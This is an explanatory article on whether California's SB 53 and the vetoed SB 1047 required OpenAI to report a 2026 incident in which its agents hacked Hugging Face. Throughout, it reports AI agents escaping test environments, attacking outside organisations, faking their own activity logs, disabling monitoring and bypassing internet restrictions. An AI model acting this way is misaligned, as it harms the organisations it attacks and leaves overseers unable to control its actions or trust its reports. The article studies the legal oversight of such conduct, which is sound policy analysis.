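### Did SB 53 require a report?

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, and defines four kinds of incident.

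| Kind of incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and this results in death or injury | No: nobody was injured |
| Harm results because a catastrophic risk has come about | No: the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No: OpenAI lost control, but nobody was injured |
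| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena worked through the conditions for the fourth kind of incident soon after the breach. They thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task, because nobody outside the company then knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Researchers who examined the incident in August have since found that agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything but deception.

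The law's exception for tests covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena agreed that the exception arguably did not apply. The exception is narrower than some press accounts suggested, including KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

They considered the last condition the hardest to meet. Most improvements in AI make some disaster slightly more likely, so if any sign of greater ability were enough to meet it, the condition would exclude almost nothing. A breach that did limited damage to one company is also far less serious than mass casualties.

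A court could reasonably find that the incident demonstrated a material increase in risk, though OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for not reporting it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, though not at the scale the definition requires. The fourth category of incident, unlike the other three, requires increased risk rather than injury or damage. A benchmark score can show that a model is able to attack a company, but this incident showed that models would do so without being asked and that their developer would not stop them in time.

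California's officials agreed with OpenAI on that question. At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke about two weeks before the researchers published their findings on the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

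Snow's answer leaves open whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. The company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of that statement does not mention Cal OES. Hugging Face also told the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law, and the first yearly summary from Cal OES, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised totals, so the public may never learn whether OpenAI reported the breach.

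A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Getting around monitoring is what the category describes, and the exception for tests would not apply if the agents did this during ordinary work. It would still be unclear whether they used deception and how much their behaviour added to catastrophic risk.

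### How SB 1047 would have treated the same events

SB 1047 would have required a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The version the Legislature passed listed four ways an incident could arise, and two clearly fit the breach: a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required an injury or deception, and the reporting duty had no exception for tests.

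Under SB 1047, the incident also had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", so OpenAI could have used the same argument that is its best one under SB 53. The argument would have been weaker under SB 1047 because the increase did not have to be material, the damage threshold was $500 million instead of $1 billion, and the damage could come from a series of attacks. A developer also had to report once it had facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so it could not have waited until it was certain.

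Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right if the models cost more than $100 million to train, but OpenAI has not disclosed the cost.

SB 1047's earlier reporting deadline would have made little difference for this attack, which was already public. Counting from 21 July, when OpenAI announced what its models had done, a report would have been due by 24 July under SB 1047 and by 5 August under SB 53.

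The larger difference between the two laws concerns the weeks before the attack. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. SB 1047 would have required it to decide whether models breaking out of their test environments was a critical failure of controls. If it had decided that it was, the Attorney General would have known weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a developer must report an escape that injures nobody only if the escape meets every condition of the deception category.

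Arnold and Llerena argued that officials often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a greater danger until the developer supplies the facts. Current laws require the developer to supply those facts only if the incident did involve deception or point to a greater danger. They proposed making model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included such a rule for stolen weights, but Wiener dropped it that September.

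They also noted that a compliant report needs to contain little more than the date and a short summary. It would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether similar incidents had happened before. They wanted agencies to have the power to request such details.

### Outside investigation by permission

Public information on those questions comes mainly from OpenAI and two research groups it invited in, METR and Redwood Research. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited the groups to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had seen irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Calvin thought they had done a good job on the agents but had said almost nothing about the company.

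An auditor under SB 1047 would instead have started with the developer's own compliance and internal controls. The first audits were due in 2026, so one might not have been finished by July, and an auditor working a few weeks a year could have missed the escapes. But the developer could not have excluded its own conduct from the audit.

SB 53's rules on internal use might have helped more than its incident rules. The prototype was for research only, so OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on it. OpenAI did have to send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to pass those summaries on. Arnold and Llerena found such limits in state laws confusing, because the summaries are among the most likely places for an early warning to appear.

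### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. After the breach, the company deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted access to it. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions, it stopped most work that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

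Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests.

Both companies acted voluntarily. No California official ordered a pause, and SB 53 gives none that power. In a letter, fifteen state attorneys general, not including California's, asked OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They also told the company to preserve its records.

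The pauses suggest that both companies could already stop training and testing when they chose to, so a legal duty to be able to shut down might not have changed anything. OpenAI probably had the capability but did not decide to use it in time. It restarted its evaluations on 8 July, and its own timeline leaves open questions, including who authorised the restart and what happened to the warning from late May, according to TNW's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The agents attacked Hugging Face within days of the restart.

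SB 1047 would have dealt with part of this problem. It would have required OpenAI to write down in advance the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. If those conditions had included a model escaping its test environment, carrying on after the earlier escapes would have broken the law. But OpenAI would have chosen the conditions, and few companies would have promised a full shutdown in response to a failed test, because it meant stopping every copy the company controlled, including the public service. A sensible protocol would have included smaller steps, such as suspending one test, but the bill did not require them.

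SB 1047 also had no rules on restarting, and the decision to restart turned out to matter most. The bill's duty of reasonable care would have been more useful here than its shutdown duty. Section 22603(a)(8) required developers to use reasonable care in taking other measures to keep a model from posing an unreasonable risk, with no exception for testing. Switching off a model's safeguards and giving it a hacking task in an environment that its predecessors had already escaped would have been hard to defend under that standard.

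SB 1047's separate exception for testing might not have protected OpenAI either. The bill let developers use a model before completing its safety assessment only for training and "reasonable evaluation". A court could have found that an evaluation in a poorly contained environment was not reasonable. The ban on uses that posed an unreasonable risk would then have applied from the day the test began.

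### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

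On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office called the breach "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, stonewalled the investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up.

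The suit relies on two older bodies of law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Press accounts do not mention a claim for penalties under SB 53.

That choice makes sense if the breach was not a reportable incident and OpenAI's framework did not clearly forbid what the company did. SB 53 has no general rule against careless testing. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta can challenge the testing itself as unfair and the company's assurances as deceptive. He can also seek court orders, which SB 53 provides for only in its whistleblower rules. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force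 OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. Those rules on conduct are close to what SB 1047's duty of care would have required.

The money at stake looks small next to the penalties in SB 1047. The state wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Under SB 1047, a violation that harmed someone else's property would have carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, a cap of at least $10 million for a covered model.

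The nuisance claim is more ambitious. California law defines a public nuisance as something that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and so far the agents have harmed a limited number of organisations. The state's case therefore depends on risk. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state cites possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court that accepted this would weigh precaution against danger much as it does in a negligence case, but without waiting for a disaster. SB 1047 would have explicitly given the Attorney General the power to act before a disaster, whereas under nuisance law he has to persuade a judge that he already has it.

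OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the large AI laboratories had found, and pointed to the technical reports and new safeguards OpenAI had published since July. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The complaint about being singled out is fair, but it is a weaker defence of OpenAI's conduct, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. A day after the suit was filed, no court had ruled on either claim, and the case may take years.

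The figure of 80 also helps show how well disclosure works, because it was higher than both the number OpenAI had made public and the number outside researchers had found. The state says it got the figure from OpenAI during the company's dealings with the Attorney General's office, and that it has received little other information about the incidents.

### Washington and the other states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws, partly by directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and only Congress, or a court that finds a conflict with federal law or the Constitution, can stop California from enforcing one. SB 53 remained in force in 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office counts three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, and he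 opposed all three.

The federal government did not replace the state laws with a binding standard. On 29 September 2026, the anniversary of both the SB 1047 veto and the SB 53 signing, Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Newsom had promised in 2025 to align SB 53 with national standards that were at least as protective, but because the accord is voluntary, it gives California no such standard to align with.

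Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that the Federal Trade Commission was nonetheless examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over dangers to consumers. A Republican senator had also opened an inquiry into the breach. TNW contrasted this with the European Union, where the AI Act imposes a legal duty to report serious incidents.

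New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, according to Arnold and Llerena, so a developer could make the same argument against reporting the Hugging Face breach in all three states. Illinois's law also provides for independent audits, which California had dropped. In California, a plaintiff or the Attorney General could still ask a court to make the company hand over an audit done for Illinois.

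### SB 813 and AB 1405

California returned to outside checks in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 enrols AI auditors and sets minimum standards for them. But SB 53 does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so AB 1405 can improve only the audits that companies choose to buy or that another law requires.

It does not change what negligence law requires of a developer. A company that skips an audit breaks no rule, and a jury would still ask what a reasonably careful developer would have done. A report from an auditor who met state standards would carry more weight with that jury, whichever side it helped.

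As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence would change the standard of care in practice, because the parties would argue in court about whether the certificate was valid rather than how careful the developer had been. Without the defence, a certificate would be ordinary evidence of care, like compliance with any other technical standard. Mackenzie Arnold and Gabriel Weil had warned the governor's experts against limiting developers' existing liability.

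### Calls for stronger duties

Wiener's view of SB 53 shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". After the state decided that the breach was not reportable, he was among those who told Mission Local that giving up SB 1047 had been a mistake. Calvin argued that SB 1047 would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to do more to avoid losing control of their models. A former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

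Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna both said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna still preferred federal rules and wanted an AI Safety Institute with the power to regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blamed for the incident. Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for independent testing and disclosure of security incidents to be mandatory, according to Fortune (2026). Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general also urged Congress to act.

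OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom signed an executive order that called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, two years after he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The research could answer questions SB 1047 left open, such as how to stop agents that have spread to machines outside the developer's control, but it does not require developers to install any kill switch that results.

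Wiener's next step, in early September, was to join legislators from New York and Illinois in asking the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). He was running for Congress, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to support him. A pact would be quicker than legislation and could cover companies in every state, but any company could leave it, and four had already dropped or loosened their promises to pause.

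Newsom's office told Mission Local that "SB 53 was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's only provision for such updates is yearly advice from the Department of Technology to the Legislature, first due by 1 January 2027. That advice covers the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which determined whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported to the state.
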